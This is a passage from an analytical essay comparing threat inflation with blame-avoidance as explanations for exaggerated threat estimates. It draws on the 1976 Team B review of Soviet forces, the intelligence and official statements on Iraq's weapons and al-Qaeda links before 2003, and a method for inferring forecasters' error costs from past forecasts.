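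The panel's inference from Soviet military writings was also weak. Generals write about how to win wars because that is their job, so their writings do not prove that their political leaders expect to win. At the end of the Cold War, a Pentagon contractor interviewed former senior Soviet defense officials. History News Network reports that the interviews showed Soviet leaders recognized nuclear war as a catastrophe even while they supported preparations to fight one. The panel was therefore right that the Soviets were preparing to fight a nuclear war, but most likely wrong that their leaders expected to win it.

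Team B was also wrong to treat the size of the Soviet force as proof of aggressive aims. The panel wrote that the buildup "certainly exceeds any requirement for mutual deterrence". Garthoff replies that the United States had built a larger force while claiming to want only deterrence. The Soviets added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers from 1968 to 1972, and the United States had added 1,060 from 1963 to 1967. The United States then stopped adding missiles and put more warheads on the ones it had. In 1980 it still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000.

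### Treating missing evidence as a bad sign

Navies usually find submarines by listening for them. If the Soviets had developed another way to detect American missile submarines, they might have been able to destroy the part of the US deterrent that was hardest to attack. American intelligence had found no sign of such a system. Garthoff writes that Team B considered this lack of evidence ominous rather than reassuring.

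A lack of evidence makes a secret program more likely only if finding none is more likely with a program than without one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a program exists, and that a real program would leave a detectable trace half the time. If she searches and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11%. (A hidden program accounts for 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, no program accounts for 0.8, and 0.1 out of 0.9 is about 11%.) If a real program would always stay hidden, the chance stays at 20%. It could rise if, for example, Soviet scientists suddenly stopped publishing on a subject they had written about for years, but Garthoff mentions no such clue. At most, the panel could have said that the lack of evidence proved little.

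In 1961, the Air Force had reasoned similarly about missing launch sites. One of its intelligence officers at the time, George Keegan, was head of Air Force intelligence when he briefed Team B.

But the panel's members did not all reason this way. The CIA's minutes of their meetings, released as *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), record a discussion of whether the Soviets might fire missiles on a low, fast path that would cut warning time. Wolfowitz said that the Soviets tended to conceal important capabilities. General Jasper Welch answered that they had little to gain by hiding this one. Graham said that the agencies could reasonably expect to detect any tests, and warned against pushing intelligence to prove a negative. The panel should have applied this good advice to submarines.

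### The panel's forecasts

Most of what the panel said about Soviet intentions is hard to check, but it also made claims about weapons and spending.

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | 500 by 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile ICBM | Wrong to expect only a small program | The Soviets deployed none |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | Conversion into an ICBM a "serious concern" | The Soviets converted none |
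| Mobile missile defense | The Soviets would field one | They did not |
| Military effort | Growing, and unlikely to be limited by the economy | Spending growth had just slowed |
| Next ten years | Possible superiority and direct military challenges to the West | By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament |

The panel also overestimated the range of the Backfire, a medium bomber. The Air Force argued that it could threaten the United States, while the CIA held that it was meant for war in Europe and Asia, which is how the Soviets used it. The panel also overestimated the accuracy of the two newest Soviet ICBMs, which fed fears that they could destroy American missiles in their silos. The panel thought that Soviet civil defense was part of a plan to survive and win a nuclear war. By early 1980, CIA studies estimated that an attack would immediately kill about 85 million Soviet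 citizens if the Soviets had made little or no preparation, and about 15 million even if they had evacuated the cities and filled the shelters.

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the 1976 estimate were wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the danger look greater. Random mistakes would sometimes have made it look smaller. He adds that the country needed a more imaginative "Team C", since neither the agencies nor the panel foresaw a weakening Soviet Union whose leader wanted to end the arms race.

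Team B's Backfire forecast was wrong, but that alone is not inflation, since nobody in 1976 could have known that the Soviets would build 235 of them. The panel also made claims that were unjustified when it wrote them. It treated missing evidence about submarines as a warning. It encouraged readers to imagine the worst by writing that it would be "difficult to overestimate" the Soviet effort on beam weapons for missile defense. It also said there was no evidence that Soviet leaders accepted any part of mutual deterrence, which Garthoff calls demonstrably untrue.

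The panel's treatment of the Soviet economy was overconfident too. The panel attacked the estimates for suggesting that the needs of the civilian economy might restrain Soviet military growth. According to the CIA minutes, Pipes told his colleagues that Soviet society made no distinction between civilian and war expenditures. Soviet leaders may have thought this way, but using factories and workers to build tanks still left fewer to produce civilian goods such as tractors.

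### The Senate committee and the panel's defenders

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought it legitimate for outsiders to review the estimates and found that the panel on objectives had made some valid criticisms. But it concluded that the panel reflected "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion" and that its makeup had predetermined the outcome. The agencies had made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate prominent experts. Pipes describes a young analyst at the November 1976 meeting who sat with his mouth open, unable to answer the first question from a panel member.

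Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the estimates already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA or the State Department. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the panel's one-sidedness. He wrote that it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with earlier estimates because the panel's purpose was to find out why those estimates had gone wrong. A similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of analysts who had doubted the missile gap.

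Moynihan's comparison is good, but it works only if the organizers know which way the current estimates are wrong. In 1962 they would have known, because satellites had already shown that the missile gap did not exist. In 1976 the board knew that the estimates of the 1960s had been too low and assumed that those of the 1970s were also too low.

Pipes denies that the panel decided on its conclusions beforehand, and cites its work schedule as proof. The minutes weaken this defense. At a meeting on August 18, a week before Pipes says the panel first met, those present agreed that the estimate rested on "unwarranted assumptions", such as the idea that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The agency did not expect to complete the panel's library of documents until August 23. Some members, Graham in particular, already knew the estimates well, so they may have been stating a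 considered opinion. Those at the meeting also agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief". Pipes says officials had told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate.

Pipes has a fair complaint about the Senate's procedure. He says that Harold Ford, the retired CIA officer who drafted the committee's report, relied mainly on the CIA's liaison to the panel. Pipes and two colleagues read the draft only after Graham had heard about it informally. The committee then removed personal accusations before publishing the report.

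Pipes mainly argued that a claim's truth does not depend on the motives of the person making it. Nobody would answer a doctor's diagnosis of a fatal illness by accusing the doctor of ill will towards the patient. Pipes complained that the press and the politicians had speculated endlessly about why the panel said what it said and had never asked whether the Soviets were seeking nuclear superiority. Senator Malcolm Wallop made a related criticism, faulting the committee for declining to judge whose estimates were correct. He argued that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy.

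Moynihan was right to propose judging a line of argument by how well it "predicted and explained recent events", but that test has done the panel the most damage. In 1978 the most recent evidence he had was the agencies' missile forecasts from the previous dozen years, which had been wrong. On the evidence of the next ten years, the panel did worse than the agencies it criticized. In 2025 NIPP, a defense think tank, published a selection from the panel's report as *Intelligence Report of Team B*. Its introduction praises the panel for exposing mistakes that persist in American intelligence but does not discuss the panel's forecasts.

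### Did Team B cause the later overestimates?

Garthoff uses a 1989 CIA review of the agency's own forecasts to show that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize their long-range forces. Of 17 new or improved weapons, 10 entered service later than the agencies predicted and only one entered earlier. In 1975 the agencies expected the Soviets to replace 94% of their old heavy bombers by 1985, but the Soviets replaced about 15%.

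The agencies also overestimated the growth of Soviet defense spending. From 1976 to 1983 they estimated that it was growing by 4–5% a year. In 1982 CIA analysts worked out that it had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. Over seven years, a budget growing by 4–5% a year would become 32–41% larger, compared with about 15% larger at 2% a year.

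Team B did not cause most of this. The overestimates began two years before the panel met. The agencies' estimates of missile accuracy moved towards the panel's after 1976, but Garthoff attributes this to Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 that went better than expected. The CIA had been expressing gradually more worry about the larger question of Soviet aims since 1974. By March 1980 it had gone back to describing rough nuclear parity and mutual deterrence, which it would hardly have done if the panel's views had come to dominate its estimates.

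The agencies' forecasts of Soviet warhead numbers are the best evidence for the panel's influence. From 1970 to 1977 the forecasts tended to be too high, but the true number fell within their range. From 1978 to 1985 even the low end of the range was too high. This timing is consistent with the panel's influence, but there is another explanation for the later years. The United States never ratified SALT II, signed in 1979, and the estimators then assumed that its limits would not restrain the Soviets.

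Pipes wrote that the CIA drastically revised its 1976 draft after meeting his panel, and that the estimates after 1976 were better in every respect than the ones he had criticized. Howard Stoertz, who ran the 1976 estimate, replied in a letter to the magazine that had published Pipes's article. He said some changes did respond to the panel's valid points, but concern had been growing for years because of what the Soviets were building. The Senate committee also rejected a newspaper's report that the panel had reversed the estimate, and Garthoff, writing after most of the records had become public, found no significant changes. If Pipes is nevertheless right about his influence, his panel shares the blame for a decade of overestimates.

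Much of the record has a simpler explanation. Soviet spending on new weapons stopped growing around 1976, and nobody in Washington noticed for six years. Analysts who expected the earlier pace to continue would have predicted too many new weapons, too soon, without any wish to exaggerate. This explains the estimates of the late 1970s better than those made after 1982, which were still too high even though the CIA had found the slowdown.

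Fear of blame may have contributed. The agencies had been publicly embarrassed for underestimating Soviet missiles, and Tetlock and Mellers would expect them to lean towards overestimating afterwards. Pipes says that in the draft his panel saw in October 1976, the analysts had inserted remarks "for purposes of self-protection", saying that Soviet aims might not be purely defensive. He was their opponent and was guessing at their reasons, but analysts who feared missing a second threat would write such remarks. Someone at a meeting of the outside panels, whose name the CIA has withheld, observed that periods of underestimation and overestimation tend to follow each other. If the panel had taken that seriously, it might have asked whether a period of overestimation had already begun.

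The politicians' use of the spending figures looks less innocent. Officials in the Carter and Reagan administrations cited the 4–5% growth to argue for more American defense spending. The CIA quietly told Congress the lower figure in 1983. Garthoff writes that Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, and other spokesmen then stopped mentioning the subject. Repeating the old figure in good faith was threat emphasis, but letting the public go on believing it after the correction comes closer to inflation, because by then the officials had reason to know it was wrong.

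### What moved the panel

Budgets explain little about Team B. Most of its members were academics, retired officers or former diplomats with no agency to fund. The Air Force's view of the Backfire bomber may have got into the report through Welch, a serving Air Force general, and John Vogt, who had just retired from the service and wrote the paper on the bomber. But that does not explain why a historian of Russia and a former ambassador to Moscow agreed with the rest. Fear of blame explains even less, because the panel would dissolve within months and no inquiry would have held its members responsible for a surprise attack.

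The evidence of policy advocacy is much better. Garthoff writes that several members of the advisory board were then helping to organize the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against détente and SALT. Nitze co-founded it, and Pipes joined its executive committee in 1977 and wrote a statement for it on why the Soviet Union wanted the second SALT agreement. By Pipes's account, Reagan chose nearly thirty of the group's members for high posts in his first weeks. In early December 1976, before their work was officially over, the panel's members discussed how to get their conclusions to a wider audience. Pipes suggested publishing articles without the classified material and raised the possibility of using the Freedom of Information Act to get the report released. The minutes do not show that anyone planned an illegal leak, and the Senate committee could not determine who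 had given the story to the press.

But the panel's members also seem to have believed what they wrote. In the minutes of Team B's meetings, they said much the same things as in the report and made no admissions like those that officers made privately in the Vietnam dispute. They also argued as if they wanted to get the answer right. Graham thought the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as "a fringe benefit". Vogt disagreed, and said the Soviets would rather avoid a war and wanted forces so strong that the United States would be afraid to use its own.

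Pipes held to his view for years after it could help him win the argument over the 1976 estimate. When Stoertz suggested that Soviet behavior since 1977 had cast doubt on it, Pipes conceded that Soviet writers now boasted less about winning a nuclear war, but said Soviet leaders had learned from the publicity about Team B to keep quiet. He had taken their earlier boasts at face value, yet he treated their silence as concealment. This is how someone with a motivated belief treats contrary evidence, but it would be odd behavior for a liar, who could have claimed instead that the panel's warning had worked.

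Overcorrection helps explain why such people had an audience. The agencies had missed the Soviet missile buildup, and the more worried experts had been closer to the truth. It was natural for others to listen to them and for them to think they would be right again. The mistake was to apply a lesson about the number of missiles in the 1960s to Soviet spending, bombers and intentions in the late 1970s, when the buildup was slowing.

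Whether this was threat inflation depends on the definition. Rosenberg's definition requires knowing exaggeration, and there is no good evidence that anyone on the panel doubted its conclusions, so by that definition the report was threat emphasis. It was inflation by Benjamin Friedman's definition, because it gave an exaggerated sense of danger. If inflation means going beyond the evidence to change a policy, the passages on submarines, beam weapons and mutual deterrence most likely qualify, even though the panel was sincere. The advisory board is more to blame than the panel. Its members already believed that the estimates were too low, some of them wanted to end détente, and they arranged for a question to be put only to people who agreed with them.

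## Which motive explains the warnings about Iraq's weapons?

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. Both governments had warned that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones. American officials had also said that he was working with al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. After the invasion, search teams found no significant stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

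The errors in intelligence analysts' estimates of Iraq's weapons seem to come mostly from excessive caution after they had missed an earlier threat. American leaders told the public more than their analysts had concluded, somewhat more about the nuclear program and much more about Iraq's links to al-Qaeda, to win support for a war.

### What British analysts learned from 1991

In September 1990, soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which issues the government's agreed intelligence assessments, considered how close Iraq was to a nuclear bomb. It judged that Iraq needed at least three years to start producing the uranium or plutonium for the core, and another year to have enough for one weapon. The analysts assumed that Iraq was enriching uranium only with centrifuges. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had tried four methods and made the most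 progress with one other than centrifuges. They concluded that without the war Iraq could have built a bomb by 1993.

The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, counts this as an underestimate of at least two years and says the discovery strongly affected British assessments from then on. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann, in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), thinks the estimates made before the Gulf War were basically accurate. He cites inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who found that Iraq had probably been four to five years from having enough uranium, though eighteen months was possible on assumptions generous to Iraq. If Kaufmann is right, analysts spent a decade compensating for an error they had barely made, because they believed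 they had made it.

Butler's committee also found that after May 1991, analysts stopped explaining the worst-case assumptions behind an estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons. Before the Gulf War, they had calculated that Iraq's plants could make 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical agent a year. They assumed two years of production at full capacity, which gave a stockpile of 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes. This was a reasonable figure to give commanders whose troops might be gassed, and the analysts explained their assumptions at the time.

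Iraq later declared that it had made only 3,859 tonnes in the program's history. It said it had put 3,315 tonnes into weapons and used about 80% of those in its war with Iran. If that was true, it had at most about 1,200 tonnes left by the Gulf War. UN inspectors could not fully verify the declaration. But even an honest declaration would have looked thousands of tonnes short to a reader who had forgotten that the 6,000-tonne figure assumed factories running at full capacity. Because Iraq had lied repeatedly, an innocent discrepancy also looked like another lie.

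For a while the estimates came down. In August 1995 British analysts thought it unlikely that Iraq had a significant hidden stock of chemical weapons. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, had just defected and told them there was none left. But after he defected, Iraq admitted to an extensive biological weapons program. By June 1996 the analysts no longer believed that Iraq had destroyed this program, although Butler's committee could see no reliable intelligence behind the change.

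Analysts who discover that a government has lied to them should trust it less, whether or not they fear blame. But Butler's committee noticed that past underestimates had a more lasting effect on the analysts than past overestimates, some of which were large. In November 1990 a single report led the analysts to estimate Iraq's chemical stockpile at 15,000 to 22,000 tonnes. In April 1991 they thought Iraq might have as many as 600 ballistic missiles left, and in January 1992 they estimated that around 100 were still hidden. Analysts who learned equally from both kinds of mistake would have become warier of alarming reports as well as of Iraqi denials.

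People who expect more blame for a miss than for a false alarm would remember mainly the misses, but so would people worried about soldiers' lives rather than their own careers. Butler's committee thought it would have been irresponsible to send troops into battle on the assumption that Iraq had no chemical weapons. The danger to troops is a good reason to issue protective suits, but it isn't evidence that the weapons exist.

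Butler's committee called the nuclear assessments "thorough, balanced and measured", which does not fit the theory that analysts were overreacting to an earlier miss. The most famous miss concerned nuclear weapons, so those assessments should have been the most exaggerated. But in December 2000 British analysts still thought Iraq would need at least five years to build a bomb. The committee found the chemical and biological assessments over-cautious and in places worst-case. Those programs are much easier to hide, because factories that make pesticides or medicines can also make weapons. The lesson of 1991 seems to have distorted the assessments most where analysts had the least evidence to correct it.

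Much of the evidence behind the warnings was bad. After the war, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service rechecked its five main human sources on Iraq. One had passed on hearsay about some subjects, another had relied on a doubtful informant, and the service withdrew the reports of a third as unreliable. It still considered the remaining two reliable, and their reports had been less worrying than those of the other three.

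In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons under the Joint Intelligence Committee's authority. Prime Minister Tony Blair then told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Ministers had seen warnings in the original assessments about how little intelligence there was, but those warnings did not reach the public. Butler's committee later concluded that the dossier's judgments went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence but not beyond them.

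### The American estimate of October 2002

US intelligence agencies set out their view in a National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a later presidential inquiry, the agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had restarted its nuclear program and could assemble a bomb by the end of the decade.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) reviews each judgment in the estimate. On chemical weapons, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile, but they put it at 100 to 500 metric tons and wrote that Iraq had added much of this in the last year. They also judged that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's weapons work, because Iraq was hiding the rest.

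The committee attributed the failure to poor analysis, inadequate collection and "group think", in which people who share an assumption stop testing it. It did not attribute the failure to pressure from the administration (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). The agencies' conduct during the investigation fits this diagnosis. In October 2003 the committee's staff asked them for any intelligence that contradicted their conclusions. The agencies took about a month to provide it, and in the meantime reported finding six more volumes of material that supported their conclusions.

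Whether officials pressed analysts is still disputed. Kaufmann collects mostly anonymous complaints from serving and retired analysts at the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere. In one case where the people are named, Robert Joseph of the National Security Council staff asked Alan Foley, a CIA expert, to approve a line for the president's State of the Union address saying that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Foley said the story was not credible. Joseph kept pressing until Foley agreed that the British had reported it. This is good evidence of pressure over a speech, but it does not show that pressure changed the estimate, which the agencies had finished months earlier.

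In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, a speech he gave as the Senate committee's Democratic chairman, Rockefeller (2008) said the committee's work had also revealed pressure on analysts to link Iraq to the September 11 attackers. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if officials behaved differently on weapons than on al-Qaeda. They had little need to press analysts who already believed Iraq had the weapons, but most analysts did not believe it had a partnership with al-Qaeda.

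### The aluminum tubes

In early 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes from Hong Kong. Until then, according to The New York Times, they had agreed that Iraq had not resumed its nuclear weapons program. Most of the agencies came to think Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, but the Energy Department's technical experts and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were probably for conventional weapons, such as rockets.

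Those who doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges had good reasons. Kaufmann notes that Iraq's centrifuge designers had abandoned the tubes' alloy before 1991, that the coating suited rockets but not centrifuges, and that Iraq had ordered far more tubes than it could have used for enrichment. He also counts CIA analysts among the doubters, but this is hard to reconcile with the estimate, in which only the Departments of Energy and State dissented on the tubes.

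On September 8, 2002, before the estimate existed, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". An official could honestly have believed that the tubes were for centrifuges, since most of the agencies did. But by saying "only", Rice denied that they had another plausible use, though the government's own nuclear experts thought the other use more likely.

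In the estimate itself, the State Department's bureau wrote that the tubes were central to the case for a revived nuclear program and that it did not think they were for nuclear use. The CIA published an unclassified version that October. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two texts and found that the public one made the agencies look more confident and more united. The public version left out the Energy and State dissents. Kaufmann counts forty caveats and dissents that the administration kept secret. *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, from Britain's Iraq Inquiry, points out that the public text did acknowledge that some did not believe the tubes were meant for centrifuges. But readers could not tell that these skeptics included the Energy Department, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories.

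President Bush did know about the disagreement. The National Journal reported in 2006 that his one-page summary of the estimate had mentioned the positions of both departments. He cited the tubes in his January 2003 State of the Union address without saying that their purpose was disputed. Officials later told The New York Times that they had relied on assurances from George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence. Bush may have believed the majority because of those assurances, but they don't explain why he didn't mention the dissent.

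### The link to al-Qaeda

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) compared five major speeches and other statements with the intelligence available when officials made them. Its harshest findings concern statements about Iraq's links to al-Qaeda.

One claim was that Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague in April 2001. Kaufmann traces it to a single Czech informant. The FBI and the CIA concluded that there had been no meeting, partly because Atta seemed to have been in Virginia at the time. By April 2002 they had been telling the administration this for months. In September 2002, Vice President Cheney called the report "credible" on television.

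In August 2002 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, pressed two FBI agents to admit that they could not prove Atta had not gone to Prague. He had earlier served on Team B, which gave just as little weight to the lack of evidence about Soviet submarine detection.

Officials also claimed that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members. The agencies had reports of this but doubted them. In a speech in Cincinnati on October 7, Bush said "we've learned" that Iraq had trained the group in making bombs, poisons and gases. According to the Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*, he left out all the estimate's cautions about the information's reliability. Abu Zubaydah, a captured al-Qaeda planner, had told his questioners that the group's leaders had discussed working with Saddam and rejected the idea. The administration kept this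 secret as well.

| Subject | What US agencies thought | What officials told the public | What the Senate committee found in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Iraq had both | Iraq "possesses" both | Mostly in line with the intelligence, though early statements on chemical production hid uncertainty |
| Nuclear program | Most thought Iraq had restarted it; State disagreed, and Energy doubted the tubes | Iraq had restarted it, and the tubes were evidence | Supported, but silent about the disagreement |
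| Training of al-Qaeda | Reports of doubtful reliability | Iraq had trained its members | Not supported |
| Atta in Prague | No meeting took place | The report was "credible" | Not confirmed |
| Weapons for terrorists | Saddam was unlikely to provide them | He was prepared to provide them | Contradicted by the intelligence |

British analysts had much the same information about al-Qaeda and a similar history of missed threats. But Butler's committee found that they reported contacts between Iraq and the group but no cooperation, which they thought unlikely because of "mutual mistrust". Osama bin Laden despised Saddam's secular government. So analysts who leaned towards the worst case on chemical weapons did not do so on Iraq's links with al-Qaeda.

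American officials had their own reason to fear blame, because they had been in office on September 11. They might well have wanted to act on even a very small chance that Saddam would arm terrorists, as Cheney reportedly did. Fear of blame would explain the policy, but not why Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, said he had "bulletproof" evidence linking Saddam to terrorists. Officials more likely left out the doubts because voters and members of Congress would not have supported a war over a very small chance.

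Rockefeller also says that when the CIA would not accept a link between Iraq and the September 11 attacks, a Pentagon policy office wrote its own analysis and presented it to senior policymakers. The Defense Department's inspector general later found this inappropriate. Asking for a second opinion is reasonable, but this office had already tried to change the CIA's opinion.

### Did officials repeat an honest error?

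Rice defended the administration in 2005 by saying that it had given the public its best estimate, which was also "the best estimate of the intelligence community". The Carnegie Endowment article that quotes her (2005) disputes this, but her defense was largely accurate for the claims about chemical and biological weapons. Even Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors looking for these weapons, later wrote that his gut feeling had been that Iraq still had banned items. Rockefeller, a critic of the administration, acknowledged that many of its statements had matched the intelligence, although the intelligence was flawed. The defense fails for the claims about al-Qaeda, because the agencies had not made the error that officials were supposedly repeating.

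Critics reply that policy came first and shaped both the intelligence and its use. The historian John Prados, writing for the National Security Archive, notes that the CIA had a draft of its public paper in July 2002, before the estimate it supposedly summarized. Congress asked for the estimate in September. According to Rockefeller, Senator Bob Graham made the request, and senators received the estimate three days before they expected to vote on the war. If the administration had needed the estimate to make up its mind, it would probably have asked for it earlier. According to another Carnegie Endowment analysis, official statements became much more alarming from mid-2002 with no apparent new evidence to justify the change.

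Blair explained this timing to Butler's committee by saying that Iraq's weapons programs had not sped up, but that he was less willing to tolerate them after September 11. Wolfowitz told an interviewer in May 2003 that the US administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction as a reason for war because it was "the one issue that everyone could agree on".

This is strong evidence that American leaders chose the policy before they had the estimate, but weaker evidence that the policy shaped the estimate. The CIA may have written the July draft to support the policy, or its analysts may already have believed what they later wrote in October. British analysts reached similar conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, and Butler's committee found no sign that policy had distorted their work. The American nuclear judgment is harder to explain as sincere belief, because the British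 were more tentative. In May 2001 they judged that Iraq was researching enrichment but added that they could not confirm it. The Americans may have been firmer partly because a firm answer suited the policy, though no document in these inquiries proves it.

The analysts' earlier miss also helped people who wanted a war make their case. In September 2002 Rumsfeld told a House committee that the best estimates before the Gulf War had put Iraq at least five to seven years from a bomb, and that the experts had been "flat wrong". By March 2003, after four months of renewed inspections, IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Cheney answered that ElBaradei was wrong and that his agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam was doing. On this reasoning, no inspection could have cleared Iraq, because finding nothing would have been taken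 as another failure by the inspectors.

Cheney may have believed his warnings about Iraq's weapons. In Britain, the Butler committee was surprised that neither policymakers nor analysts reconsidered the intelligence in early 2003, as inspectors kept finding little. People who had only made an honest mistake would have had good reason to look again, but by then both groups also had reasons not to, because the analysts had years of assessments to defend and the leaders had troops in position.

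Two of Rumsfeld's notes to his staff are compatible with both threat inflation and threat emphasis. In one, he urged them to "keep elevating the threat". Rosenberg places this memo at a time when public opinion had become an obstacle to the war, so it cannot show how the administration made its case for the invasion. In the other, written as retired generals were calling for his resignation, Rumsfeld told his staff to make Americans realize that violent extremists surrounded them. The notes show that he saw public fear as something for his department to manage, but not that he thought the danger was smaller than he wanted people to believe.

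The inquiries do not establish the motive either. Rockefeller said that where a statement lacked support, his committee "renders no judgment as to why". The committee approved the 2008 report by ten votes to five. It did not examine statements by members of Congress, some of whom had made similar claims about Iraq's weapons. During the earlier investigation, the White House refused to hand over the president's daily intelligence briefs, so the committee could not fully establish what the agencies had told him.

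Rosenberg's definition of threat inflation requires knowing exaggeration, which has not been proven against Bush and Cheney. If inflation instead means going beyond the evidence to win support for a policy, the statements about al-Qaeda clearly qualify and those about the tubes probably do. This would be true even if the warnings were sincere, because an official who feared that Saddam would arm al-Qaeda could still have told the public that the CIA thought it unlikely.

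## What evidence can separate the two motives?

Kaufmann lists four signs that set threat inflation apart from what he calls "ordinary conservatism" in judging a danger. The warner makes claims that no disinterested expert would find plausible, assumes the worst about many unrelated questions, holds reassuring evidence to a stricter standard than alarming evidence, or argues in a circle. He finds all four in the Bush administration's case against Iraq. He says the administration argued in a circle by treating Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had the weapons, and the weapons as evidence that he was hostile.

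A run of worst-case answers is suspicious because the evidence on unrelated questions should not always favor the worst case. If the evidence on each of five such questions has a one in four chance of supporting the alarming answer, it will support that answer on all five only about once in a thousand times.

Kaufmann's example of a double standard is the treatment of Hussein Kamil, the defector who had run Iraq's weapons programs. American officials used what he told UN interviewers in 1995 as proof that Iraq had lied, but they did not release his statements that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and stopped making chemical ones.

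But fear of blame can produce the same signs. An analyst who is afraid of missing a weapon will assume the worst about biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles, and will want more proof from a reassuring source than from an alarming one. British analysts reasoned much like this about Iraq in the 1990s, before anyone was arguing for an invasion. Kaufmann's signs are therefore good evidence that a warner has a motive other than accuracy, but poor evidence of which motive it is. The distinction matters less to Kaufmann's argument because he blames the officials and largely clears the intelligence agencies, though that is hard to reconcile with what the agencies wrote in October 2002. Separating the motives requires a comparison in which someone who wants money, votes or a policy would behave differently from someone who fears blame.

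### Errors and stakes

One way to separate the two motives is to check whether an agency overestimates mainly the threats it would be paid to counter. An agency that wants a bigger budget has reason to overestimate those threats, while one that fears blame has reason to overestimate any threat it would be blamed for missing, even if the money to counter it would go to another agency.

The early Cold War offers useful evidence because each American service had primary responsibility for intelligence on its Soviet counterpart. According to Garthoff, the agencies substantially overestimated the growth of the Soviet submarine force, a Soviet aircraft carrier force and the number of all-weather fighters in the mid-1950s. In 1954 they expected the Soviets to have 850 tanker aircraft for refueling bombers by 1959, but the Soviets never had more than about 70. The Navy and the Air Force would have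 received most of the money to counter these forces. But the agencies also underestimated Soviet medium bombers, which were the Air Force's subject, and Soviet ground troops, which were the Army's. The errors tended to favor the services' budgets, but not consistently.

This test is hard to apply because the agency that would be funded to counter a danger is usually also the one that would be blamed if it struck. The Air Force would have received most of the new American missiles, but it would also have had to explain the loss if a Soviet attack had destroyed its bombers on the ground. Its high estimates of Soviet missiles therefore fit either motive. Separating the motives requires a danger for which one agency would be blamed and another would be funded. If the invented director who reported 200 missiles learned that a rival agency would get the satellites, and her estimate then fell to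 50, she had most likely wanted the satellites. If it stayed at 200, she may have feared an inquiry or believed the figure.

Another kind of evidence is whether the people raising the alarm are the ones who would be blamed for missing a threat. President Eisenhower and his defense secretaries would have been blamed for a surprise missile attack far more than any senator. Yet Eisenhower and two successive secretaries had a more nuanced understanding of the nuclear balance than many of the critics who raised the alarm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. If fear of blame had driven the public alarm, the people responsible for defense should have been the loudest. This is only moderate evidence, because Eisenhower had seen the U-2 photographs and was defending his own budget.

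### Inferring costs from past errors

Economists can measure how far a forecaster leans toward one kind of error. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, assume that she made her past forecasts rationally and infer from them how bad each kind of error must have been for her.

In the simplest version, each unit of error costs a fixed amount. Suppose an analyst is estimating a number of missiles. Raising her estimate by one missile costs her something if the true number is lower, and saves her something if the true number is higher. She should keep raising it until the expected cost equals the expected saving. If α is the chance that the true number is below her estimate, she stops when

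α × (cost of each missile too many) = (1 − α) × (cost of each missile too few),

which rearranges to

(cost of each missile too few) / (cost of each missile too many) = α / (1 − α).

We can't observe α in a single forecast, but we can estimate it over many forecasts as the share of outcomes that fall below the forecast. If half of an analyst's forecasts are too high, α is 0.5 and she treats the two errors as equally bad. If 90% are too high, α is 0.9 and she treats underestimating as 9 times (0.9/0.1) as bad as overestimating. She then raises her estimate until there is only a 10% chance that the truth is higher. The shepherd boy's 10% threshold for crying wolf came from the same ratio.

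The calculation assumes that the analyst used her information well, but a careless analyst could also overestimate 90% of the time. This can be partly checked, because an analyst who overestimates on purpose should do so equally often whatever she knew when she made the forecast. Suppose she made 50 forecasts just after a rival's military parade and 50 at other times. If 45 of each 50 are too high, a single α of 0.9 explains both results. If all 50 are too high after parades but only 40 at other times, the total is still 90, but no single α explains both results, and she is probably overreacting to parades. A researcher has to choose which information to check. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (Lee and Wang, 2024) presents a procedure for choosing when there are many candidates and some may be invalid.

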